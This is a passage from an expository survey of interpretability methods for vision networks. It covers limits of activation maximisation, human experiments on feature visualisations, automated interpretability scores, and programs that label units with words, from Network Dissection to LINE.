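Whatever activation a person predicts for the half-yellow ball, the prediction will be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of the two kernels. Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a general result. They let each pixel and the activation range from 0 to 1. They also assume the user has the exact images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activations, which is more than activation maximisation can deliver in practice. Call this information $\Phi(f)$, and let $D$ be any rule for turning it into predictions, including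 a person's judgement.

Someone who ignores both images and always predicts the activation halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. This is the paper's Proposition 1. By Theorem 1, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$ of a given kind, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind with $\Phi(f')=\Phi(f)$ and

$$
\lVert f'-D(\Phi(f'))\rVert_\infty\;\geq\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}
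$$

The left side is the largest error over all possible inputs. The proof uses two functions much like $f$ and $g$. One stays at its minimum until the midpoint and then climbs, while the other reaches its maximum at the midpoint and stays there. At the midpoint they differ by the whole range, so any prediction misses one of them by at least half the range. Flat functions have many equally good "best" images, but the argument doesn't depend on these ties. The functions $f$ and $g$ have none, and sharpening the bend brings their difference as close to the full range as one likes.

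Theorem 2 covers an easier question, which is whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The half-yellow ball again gives opposite answers for the two kernels. The results depend on what the user already knows about the function:

| What the user knows about the function | Can they predict its value, exactly or to any chosen accuracy? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
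|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some data as well as possible | No | No |
| It is never steeper than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
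| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule works for every function of that kind. It doesn't mean that every prediction will be wrong.

A limit on steepness helps because it rules out sharp bends. In the example with the ball, if the limit were 1.2, the activation for the half-yellow ball would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and every other activation would be known to within 0.1. Convexity helps a little, because a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. This rules out $g$ and lowers the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter.

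The weighted sum is the most surprising row, because a first-layer kernel computes one before its ReLU. Take two kernels that each look at two pixels:

$$
p=0.94x_1-0.06x_2+0.06\qquad\qquad q=0.06x_1-0.94x_2+0.94
$$

Both $p$ and $q$ are lowest, at 0, when the first pixel is black and the second is white, and highest, at 1, when the colours are swapped. Yet for two white pixels, $p$ is 0.94 and $q$ is 0.06. The extremes show which pixel has the positive weight but not which one matters more. Fixing the overall size of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, would reveal the difference, because the image with the highest value would then be proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that penalties or different limits could also solve the problem in this case. No such shortcut is known for kernels behind many layers.

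A similar argument applies to the photographs that most excite a kernel. Two simple functions can have the same top five or ten photographs and still differ on images very close to those.

### What happens in ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. But most developers have no reason to do this, so measurements on unaltered networks matter more.

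Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes an optimised image in the same way as a photograph. They made ten optimised images for each of ten ImageNet class scores in InceptionV1. They ran these images and real photographs through the network and compared the activations layer by layer using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two images order all of a layer's activations in the same way. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

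In most of the network's layers, the optimised images were much less similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other. The gap closed only in the last few layers. The optimised image for a class therefore reaches a high score largely through early and middle layer activations that differ from those the photographs produce.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network processes any unusual image in an unusual way. They repeated the comparison with photographs from outside ImageNet, including a collection that contains none of ImageNet's classes. Two photographs of the same unfamiliar kind of object still activated the layers far more similarly than an optimised image and a photograph did. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the difference, although an optimised image may be stranger than any photograph.

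This evidence is weaker for hidden kernels because all the optimised images were for class scores. A good explanation also may not need to activate the early layers as a photograph would. A line drawing of a cat has no fur texture and would presumably activate those layers quite differently, yet it can show accurately which shape matters. The result still undermines the stronger assumption that whatever drives the kernel in an optimised image also drives it in photographs. An optimised image could excite kernel 300 by slightly raising hundreds of its input channels at once, in a combination that no lemon produces.

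Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing the test wouldn't be enough either. If a unit responds to grass and its optimised image shows a realistic cow standing on grass, the network could process that image along the same path as natural images, and a viewer could still wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

Optimised images also usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, as Geirhos and colleagues found. The gap is smaller in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained to resist adversarial patterns. In that network, some units respond slightly more to certain photographs than to their optimised images.

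Silent channels, which don't activate on any image in the training set, are the extreme case. Geirhos and colleagues found some in ResNets trained on ImageNet, and activation maximisation still produced pictures for them. In a row of ten visualisations, the five from silent channels looked as ordinary as the other five. The picture alone can't show that a channel is silent, so anyone who saw it would naturally conclude that the channel detects the pattern in it. Recording the channel's activations on a set of photographs would reveal the mistake at once.

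How strongly a unit can be activated is separate from how often it is active, even when the unit isn't silent. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied activation maximisation to features inside Stable Diffusion, which builds a picture over many time-steps. For one feature, the strongest visualisation came from a time-step at which it was less often among the most active.

Some newer methods try to keep optimised images closer to the network's normal behaviour. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes one of them, Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation, which combines random transformations with a diversity term and aims for images that activate the internal layers more naturally. The competition asked entrants to find triggers planted in an image classifier. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising a class score tended to hide these triggers behind stronger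 natural features of the class, so they switched to an objective based on the similarity of directions. A search for the maximum can therefore miss a feature the network uses if another feature excites the unit more.

### Does anyone need a guarantee for every function?

A researcher with a trained VGG16 only needs a method that works for the kernels that training produces, not for every function that a network could compute. Geirhos and colleagues discuss this objection and accept that their theorems concern the worst case. In experiments that the next section describes, people who saw optimised images could often tell which of two photographs would excite a unit more. This is compatible with the theorems, since a person's way of reading the images may work for the units in one network even though it would fail for other possible units.

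Geirhos and colleagues argue that nothing obvious prevents training from producing the functions in the proofs, because they are very simple. The kernels $f$ and $g$ each need only one bend. But no one knows how often trained kernels behave like $f$ rather than $g$. The researchers leave this as an open problem, because solving it would require a much better understanding of which networks training tends to produce.

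The theorems also concern the largest error on any possible image, including static that no camera would record. The extremes can be more useful when we measure average error instead. Suppose someone knows the two extremes for the ball and predicts that the activation rises in a straight line between them. If all shades are equally likely, the average error is 0.22 for both $f$ and $g$, compared with about 0.35 for someone who always predicts 0.5. This advantage would disappear for a kernel that stayed near 0 until the ball was almost fully yellow.

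Researchers can also run the kernel on other images. One half-yellow ball is enough to distinguish $f$ from $g$. The theorems rule out a guarantee based on the extreme images alone, so they are a good argument for also measuring activations in the middle of the range. It is hard to know what to vary, though, because a ball can change in colour, outline, size and texture, and the optimised image may not suggest which of these matters.

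If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, the pictures of simpler units should be easier for people to use. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could distinguish strongly exciting photographs from weakly exciting ones. For each unit, they started from the 20 photographs that excited it most, ran activation maximisation for 512 steps, and recorded the angle between each gradient and the next. If the activation were a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient would be constant, so every angle would be zero.

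Units whose gradients changed direction less in the first few steps of the search were somewhat easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Over all 512 steps the correlation shrank to −0.13, which could easily be chance. A second measure, how far the search deviated from a straight path between the photograph and the final image, had a correlation of 0.02. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Only the changes in direction during the first few steps showed a clear relationship, so this isn't yet a dependable way to identify kernels whose images can be trusted.

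## Do visualisations help people predict how a kernel will respond?

Extreme images might still teach people something useful about the kernels that training produces, even though no theorem guarantees that they reveal the rest of a kernel's behaviour. Researchers in Tübingen tested this by showing people images meant to explain a channel, then asking them to predict how it would respond to something new, so that each answer could be scored as right or wrong.

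### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels of InceptionV1, measuring each channel's response as its average activation before the ReLU. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that produced a very high response and nine that produced a very low one. They then chose which of two new ImageNet photographs activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

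The reference images were either photographs or optimised images made with Olah and colleagues' recipe, which can minimise an activation as well as maximise it. These are the main results, with margins of two standard errors:

| Participants and channels | Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, 45 channels | Nine from each extreme | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
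| 10 experts and 13 lay people, 80 channels | Nine from each extreme | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| 10 experts and 13 lay people, 80 channels | One strongly exciting image | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |

Participants scored close to chance without reference images, so the optimised images did help. If people either knew the answer or guessed with a 50% chance of being right, 82% correct means they knew it on 64% of trials, and 92% means they knew it on 84%.

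Borowski and colleagues included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the optimised images. Participants who saw photographs were also more confident and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels picked for their clear visualisations did only slightly better than random ones. So neither inexperience nor a poor choice of channels explains why the optimised images did worse.

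Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because participants were also making predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs in the test, but it doesn't explain why photographs also made better reference images.

The reference photographs might have helped because they looked like the correct answer. The correct photograph ranked between 91st and 110th of 50,000 by activation, so it was nearly as extreme as the reference photographs. Suppose nine reference photographs for kernel 300 show dogs with tennis balls, and so does the correct answer. Someone who thinks the kernel detects dogs will still choose correctly. An optimised image of a plain yellow disc would be a more specific explanation, but it looks less like the correct photograph. Reference photographs can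 therefore improve people's scores on this task by including things that the kernel ignores.

### Choosing between two occlusions

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by making both options from the same photograph. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited the channel and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more, again with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

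The experiment used 18 channels of InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. Each of its five conditions had 50 participants from a crowdsourcing website:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine optimised images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% to 67% |

The two lead researchers took the same test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

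People can beat chance without any reference images because covering the main object in a photograph often lowers a channel's response. Always choosing the copy that left the most prominent object visible was right 63% of the time. Always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch, such as blue sky, was equally accurate. People who saw the optimised images were about four percentage points more accurate than these rules, which use no information about the channel.

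Photographs no longer did better than optimised images. The choices were still photographs, so the fact that they were natural images can't fully explain the earlier gap. I think resemblance between whole scenes is a more likely explanation, because it can't help when both choices show the same scene. But with only 18 channels and margins of three to five points, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for photographs.

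The occlusion task mainly tests whether people know where the important feature is. In a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, the task could distinguish someone who thinks kernel 300 detects dogs from someone who thinks it detects balls. But people who think it responds to yellow, round outlines or felt would all predict a stronger response when the ball is uncovered, and they would all be marked correct even though the kernel doesn't respond to felt.

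Someone who describes a kernel correctly can still mispredict its response. If the kernel responds to tennis balls and a photograph contains two, covering either one may reduce the activation by nearly the same amount. Participants tended to do better when the two partly covered copies of a photograph differed more in activation, so some of their mistakes may have happened because the activations were similar.

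*Sparks of Explainability* reports a similar occlusion test on VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, an image network that uses attention instead of convolution. There was no significant difference between Olah and colleagues' optimised images and a control condition, or between two versions of MACO, the method that keeps the strength of each wave in the image fixed. People found the transformer harder to interpret than the two convolutional networks. The small benefit that Zimmermann and colleagues measured in InceptionV1 may therefore not carry over to other networks.

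### Larger networks and harder photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret, as they might be if their extra kernels could give each feature its own. They used the same choice between two photographs to compare nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

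The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit with each type of reference image. This required at least 63 crowdsourced participants per network. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time, and the networks differed little. ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer did worse than InceptionV1, although both were much newer. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of at least ten percentage points, so it may have missed smaller effects of network size or training data.

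Optimised images helped people less than photographs did for every network where the researchers tested both. Optimised images helped considerably more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial patterns than for an ordinary one, but photographs were still far better. When people saw photographs, their confident answers were correct more often than their less confident ones for almost every network. This was true for at most two networks when they saw optimised images, so people usually couldn't tell when they had understood the images.

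All these results come from choices between the most and least exciting photographs. The researchers then made the task harder for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one trained to match images with captions. They kept the same extreme reference images but chose less extreme photographs to ask about:

| Difficulty | Where the more exciting photograph ranked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | At the top | About 80% correct with photographs as references, fewer with optimised images |
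| Medium | 99th percentile | A sharp drop with photographs, close to chance with optimised images |
| Hard and very hard | 95th and 85th percentiles | A further drop with photographs; optimised images not tested |

A photograph at the 99th percentile excites the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do, but in a collection of a million, about 10,000 would excite it even more. Nearly all the benefit of the optimised images had disappeared by the 99th percentile. Even the hardest version compared photographs from well above and well below the middle of the range, so it didn't test whether people can predict the middling activations that most photographs produce. The half-yellow ball in the previous section shows why middling activations may be hard to predict from the extremes.

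The harder task could be unfair if different features caused the strong and moderate activations, since the reference images would then show the wrong feature. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that the activations of 15 units in InceptionV1 formed a smooth distribution with a single peak. I don't find this very convincing, because the harder task used other networks and a mixture of causes can also produce a smooth distribution. If lemons usually gave an activation of 9 and sunflowers 6, with enough variation around each, the combined distribution could still have one peak.

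Even if there were such a mixture, the low scores would reveal a fault in the explanation. A set of reference images that shows only lemons is incomplete if sunflowers also excite the kernel moderately. The test would be unfair only if it were used to measure whether people had understood the lemon images.

The units people found easiest in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder tasks. A high score on extreme photographs therefore doesn't identify the kernels whose general behaviour people understand best.

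### Scoring units without people

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that compares images. They called the result the Machine Interpretability Score.

The program uses the same task, with nine strongly exciting reference images $E^+$ and nine weakly exciting ones $E^-$. It measures how similar each new photograph $q$ is to each reference image using DreamSim, a neural network that other researchers had tuned to match human judgements of similarity. With $f$ for DreamSim's similarity, the calculation starts with two formulas:

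$$
s(q,E)=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{e\in E}f(q,e)\qquad\qquad
\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)
$$

The number $\Delta(q)$ is positive when the photograph looks more like the strongly exciting images. Let $q^+$ be the photograph that really does excite the unit more, and $q^-$ the other one. The probability of a correct choice is:

$$
p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}
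$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\alpha$ controls how large a difference in similarity must be to produce a confident choice. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

Suppose the average similarities for one pair are:

| Photograph | Similarity to exciting images | Similarity to weak images | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
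| $q^+$ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $q^-$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The two values of $\Delta$ differ by 0.4. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.16 after fitting it to human results for 5% of the units. The formula multiplies the difference by $\alpha$, which gives a probability of only 0.52. Because DreamSim's similarities range from −1 to 1, the formula could never give more than 0.66, yet the paper reports averages of 0.99 for some groups of units. The program presumably divides by $\alpha$ instead, which would give 0.92 here.

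Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the score with the human results from the study of nine networks. The correlation was 0.98 for whole-network averages and 0.80 for individual units. The second figure is close to 0.82, which they estimated was the highest possible because only about 30 people had judged each unit.

They also used the score to make new predictions. Among the units of InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50 that people hadn't yet judged, they selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network, then gave the task to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. Across the newly tested units, the human and machine scores had a correlation of 0.85, which is strong evidence that the program can predict how well people will do at this task.

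### What the score found across networks

The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score for each network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.55. The human study found no such relationship when it used photographs as references, but it compared only nine networks.

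Most of the differences between networks came from their least interpretable units. In some networks, a distinct group of units scored only slightly above 0.5, so the extreme photographs barely helped the program with them. A network's average can therefore hide that people would understand many of its kernels fairly well and others hardly at all.

Scores also depended on the layer. They fell over roughly the first fifth of a typical network, rose steadily until the last tenth, then fell again. Wider layers tended to score higher, as we would expect if having more kernels lets a network keep features separate. For convolutional and similar layers, the correlation with width was 0.94, but the researchers calculated it from the averages of five groups, which hides most of the variation between layers. They also warn that width may be related to depth or something else that affects the score.

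The researchers also followed one ResNet-50 during training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that kernels first learn simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and that harder ones replace these later. The examples they looked at fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

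Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated the score for directions instead of individual channels, using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a new set of units, only a few of which are active at once. This made little difference in a layer of InceptionV1 that already scored 0.91, but in a layer of ResNet-50 the average rose from 0.85 to as much as 0.92 when the autoencoder had ten times as many units as the layer.

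### Right answers for the wrong reasons

DreamSim compares the photographs without any information about the kernel, yet it predicts people's scores for individual units almost as well as the limited human data allow. This shows that people could succeed at the task without working out what the kernel detects, but it doesn't prove that they solve it by comparing whole images.

The score is therefore best understood as a measure of how consistent a unit's extreme photographs look. This is useful because a kernel would be hard to describe if the photographs that activate it most had nothing obvious in common. But if the photographs for kernel 300 all showed dogs with tennis balls, its score would be high whether the kernel responded to the dogs, the balls or both.

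Even the untrained ResNet-50, whose kernels had random weights, scored above chance, so a score above 50% doesn't show that a kernel has learned a meaningful feature. The extreme photographs for these random kernels suggested that the kernels depended heavily on colour.

An experiment in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) compared an untrained network with one trained on a million labelled images and two that had learned without labels. Participants saw a cluster of 24 photographs from one extreme of a channel and chose which of two other clusters matched it. Between 33 and 38 people took part for each network. The untrained network provides a baseline for how much people can match without learned features, but all the photographs came from the extremes.

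People can also succeed by elimination. Suppose that, in the worked example, the more exciting photograph looked equally similar to both sets of reference images, giving it a $\Delta$ of 0, and the other photograph had a $\Delta$ of −0.4. The difference would still be 0.4, so the program's confidence would be unchanged. The program could rule out the wrong photograph without any information about what excites the kernel. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants stressed that the weak reference images were important to their decisions.

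Those weak images can also reveal information that later layers never receive. Borowski and colleagues ranked photographs by the kernel's average activation before the ReLU, so the lowest-ranked ones may contain features that inhibit the kernel. If blue water strongly inhibited kernel 300, a participant could learn to reject photographs of the sea. But the ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so at those positions the next layer would receive the same value from this kernel for the sea as for a blank wall.

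*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of large vision networks, criticises forced-choice tasks because participants can find the answer by elimination, and how often this works varies between networks. Suppose people could score 70% on one network just by recognising its weakly exciting images, but only 55% on another. If they scored 80% on both, the networks would appear equally interpretable, even though the strongly exciting images had added 10 percentage points for the first and 25 for the second. The criticism applies most directly to comparisons between networks, such as the ranking of 835. It matters less when participants see different explanations of the same channels, as in the occlusion study.

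A better pair of photographs for kernel 300 would be a lemon and a dog without a ball. Someone who thought the kernel detected dogs would wrongly choose the dog, while someone who had noticed the yellow, round shape would choose the lemon. The Tübingen studies selected photographs by activation, not by which mistaken explanations they could expose, so a pair like this would appear only by chance.

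## Can a kernel's response be put into words, and how is the description scored?

Anyone who tests kernel 300 with images of a lemon and of a dog without a ball must already suspect that the kernel responds to round yellow objects. Once that suspicion is put into words, other people can use it to predict the kernel's response to any image and check whether the prediction is right. Networks have far too many kernels for people to describe one by one, so since 2017 researchers have built programs that write these descriptions automatically.

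### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several collections of photographs whose contents people had already outlined and named. The combined dataset, Broden, has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image and the others to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for one on a black cat's leg.

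To label a kernel, the method takes these steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the kernel's channel.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the kernel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Stretch each channel to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each label, measure how well the active pixels match the labelled ones.
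5. Give the kernel the label with the best match, and call the kernel a detector if the score is above 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU. With $M_k(x)$ for the pixels of image $x$ where kernel $k$ is active and $L_c(x)$ for the pixels with label $c$, it is:

$$
\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}
$$

The top line counts pixels that are both active and labelled. The bottom line counts pixels that are active, labelled or both.

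Suppose the collection has only three photographs, showing a tennis ball of 3,000 pixels, a lemon of 2,500 and a yellow taxi of 20,000. Kernel 300 is active on 4,000 pixels of the first photograph, including 2,400 on the ball. In the second, it is active on 2,000 pixels, including 1,800 on the lemon. It is inactive on the taxi, which isn't round.

| Label | Labelled pixels | Labelled and active | Labelled or active | IoU |
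|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 3,000 | 2,400 | 6,600 | 0.36 |
| Lemon | 2,500 | 1,800 | 6,700 | 0.27 |
| Yellow | 25,500 | 4,200 | 27,300 | 0.15 |

Network Dissection would label kernel 300 a ball detector, but no single label in the list is right. The active pixels on the lemon lower the score for "ball", and the taxi greatly lowers the score for "yellow".

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the active and labelled regions have the same total size, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to pass. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which was their main interest. For an individual kernel, though, the word "detector" can overstate how closely its response matches the labelled concept.

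The 0.5% threshold can also make it impossible for a kernel to match a common label. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of all pixels, a region covering 0.5% of them can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if every pixel in the region is that colour. A kernel that responded perfectly to a very common colour would therefore fail.

Bau and colleagues asked people to check the labels their method gave to units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 highlighted patches that strongly excited a unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The test covered only units for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the fifth convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Broden had too few colour and texture labels to describe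 most of that layer's kernels.

When the right label is missing, the program can also give a wrong description instead of none. People described one channel as responding to horizontal lines, but the program chose "crosswalk".

### Combining labels

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) lets the program join labels with AND, OR and NOT. In the example above, "ball OR lemon" marks 5,500 pixels, of which 4,200 are active, so its IoU is 4,200 / 7,300 = 0.58, which is higher than the IoU of any single label.

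There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so the search first scores each label on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of those with one more label in every allowed way, again keeps the ten best, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a chosen length.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 kernels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with 1,105 labels available. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten labels, an increase of 68%. One kernel that Network Dissection had labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

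Part of the average increase is automatic, because a search that allows ten labels can still return a single one, so the best possible score cannot fall as the limit grows. A longer formula may also fit coincidences in the collection. "Yellow AND NOT taxi" marks the same 5,500 pixels as "ball OR lemon" and so also scores 0.58, but only the second predicts a response to a red ball.

The researchers read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% of the units had learned some meaningful combination, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some units in the first group have formulas that look like nonsense. One was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and a person had to look at the pictures to see that the common element was vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

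The search can also miss the best formula. A label that scores poorly alone may drop out of the top ten before the program tries it in the best combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) solved this by calculating, for each partial formula, the highest IoU that any extension of it could reach. The program can then discard every partial formula that cannot lead to a better result than the best formula found so far. When the labels overlapped, between 10% and 40% of the formulas from the older search were not the best available. Even the best formula depends on which things people have labelled.

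### Separate descriptions for weak and strong activations

A threshold that keeps only the top 0.5% of activations leaves almost all of a kernel's behaviour undescribed. In VGG16's last block, where a channel has 196 positions, it keeps about one position per image on average. The earlier example of the half-yellow ball showed why strong activations may not reveal how a kernel behaves at weaker activations.

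In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula of three labels for each range. This required a faster search, so they estimated scores before calculating them exactly. The estimates cut the average number of formulas to check from 39,656 to 129, and the time per unit from about an hour to under two minutes.

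These are their results for the last layer of a ResNet-18:

| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with only a default description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

A default description is one like "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returned for networks with random weights. Weak activations and common colours both cover large parts of many images, so they overlap a lot by chance. The weakest range therefore had the highest IoU and the least informative descriptions.

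The IoU averaged 0.15 over all five ranges, compared with 0.08 for Mu and Andreas's method and 0.05 for Network Dissection. But La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that most of that gain came from the two weakest ranges. In the strongest range, which includes the activations that the earlier methods describe, the IoU was only 0.09.

The middle activation ranges are more informative. One unit responded to streets at every level, but in more specific surroundings as the activation rose. Another was described by "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged by eye that about 85% of 128 units had unrelated descriptions over the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among strong activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues call their figure only an indication.

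They also found that the labels from Network Dissection covered 14% of a unit's strongly active pixels on average, and the longer formulas covered 15%. Most of these pixels therefore lay outside the regions that the descriptions named.

### Descriptions without a fixed list of labels

Broden has no description for vertical rails. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a free-form phrase for each unit. According to *DeViL* (2023), MILAN was trained on more than 50,000 descriptions that people wrote after seeing the 15 images that most activated a unit, with everything outside the active regions masked.

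MILAN doesn't simply choose the most likely phrase, because a phrase like "objects" is likely for almost any set of images. It uses a score based on pointwise mutual information, which in simplified form is:

$$
\log p(\text{phrase}\mid\text{active regions})-\lambda\log p(\text{phrase})
$$

The second term penalises phrases that are common for images in general, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

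One way to test such a program is to compare its phrases with the ones people wrote for the same units. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where higher is better, MILAN averaged 0.362 and *DeViL*, a later program that translates a network's features into text, averaged 0.382. A general captioning method trained on the same descriptions scored 0.381, so *DeViL*'s special design made hardly any difference on this measure.

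This comparison has a deeper weakness because it treats a human phrase as the correct answer. The people who wrote the phrases saw only the images that most activated each unit. If the images that most activated kernel 300 all showed tennis balls, these people would write "tennis balls", and a program would score well by writing the same thing.

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to find the words that best fit a unit's activations. It needs neither images annotated with outlines nor human descriptions of units. The candidate words are the 20,000 most common in English by default, but the user can supply a different list. Describe-and-Dissect captions the image crops that strongly activate a unit, uses a language model to summarise the captions, and checks the candidate summaries by generating images from them.

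### A language model that tests its own guesses

All these programs write their descriptions after looking at a set of images, much as a person would. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, let a language model propose a description, see how the unit responds, and try again. For each unit, the loop works like this:

1. Start a scoreboard with ten ImageNet class names. Five are the classes that excite the unit most, and five are random.
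2. Ask a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to study the scoreboard and propose a new concept.
3. Have an image generator draw five pictures of the concept.
4. Run the pictures through the network and add the concept to the scoreboard, with the unit's average activation as its score.
5. Repeat the proposal, drawing and scoring ten times, then ask the language model for a phrase that sums up the three best concepts, and score that as well.

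The concept with the highest score becomes the description. For one unit, the starting class names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop ended with "weightlifting". On average, the language model generated the winning description for 25% of the units. For the rest, the winner was an ImageNet class name from the first scoreboard.

Zaigrajew and colleagues used two measures to compare LINE with three other programs, including INVERT, which they restricted to single ImageNet class names. The first comes from *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that generates images from each description and compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. Its main score, AUC, is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a random photograph does. The second measure is the correlation, over a set of photographs, between the unit's activation and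 SigLIP's score for how well the description fits each photograph. SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP.

Here are the averages for the four convolutional networks they tested, with 100 units from each:

| Program | Source of its words | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | Language model, starting from ImageNet class names | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Summaries of captions | 0.83 | 0.058 |
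| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 common English words | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | ImageNet class names | 0.84 | 0.033 |

LINE clearly has the best AUC, but on correlation it is level with Describe-and-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that LINE has the highest correlation overall, based on their average over six networks. That average includes two vision transformers that are not in the table, and the code for Describe-and-Dissect had a bug on both. In the table, CLIP-Dissect has no higher correlation than INVERT, although it chose from 20,000 words and INVERT from 1,000 class names.

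The correlations are all so small that a straight-line prediction of activation from the description would account for less than 1% of the variation between photographs. This may be partly because SigLIP's scores for how well a phrase fits a photograph can be wrong. Even so, the correlations are little evidence that any of these descriptions captures a unit's behaviour over its full range.

LINE's search and the benchmark's test both use generated images, which might have favoured LINE. When the researchers gave LINE a different image generator from the benchmark's, its AUC fell but stayed above the other methods'. The correlation, which uses no generated images, was about the same with either generator.

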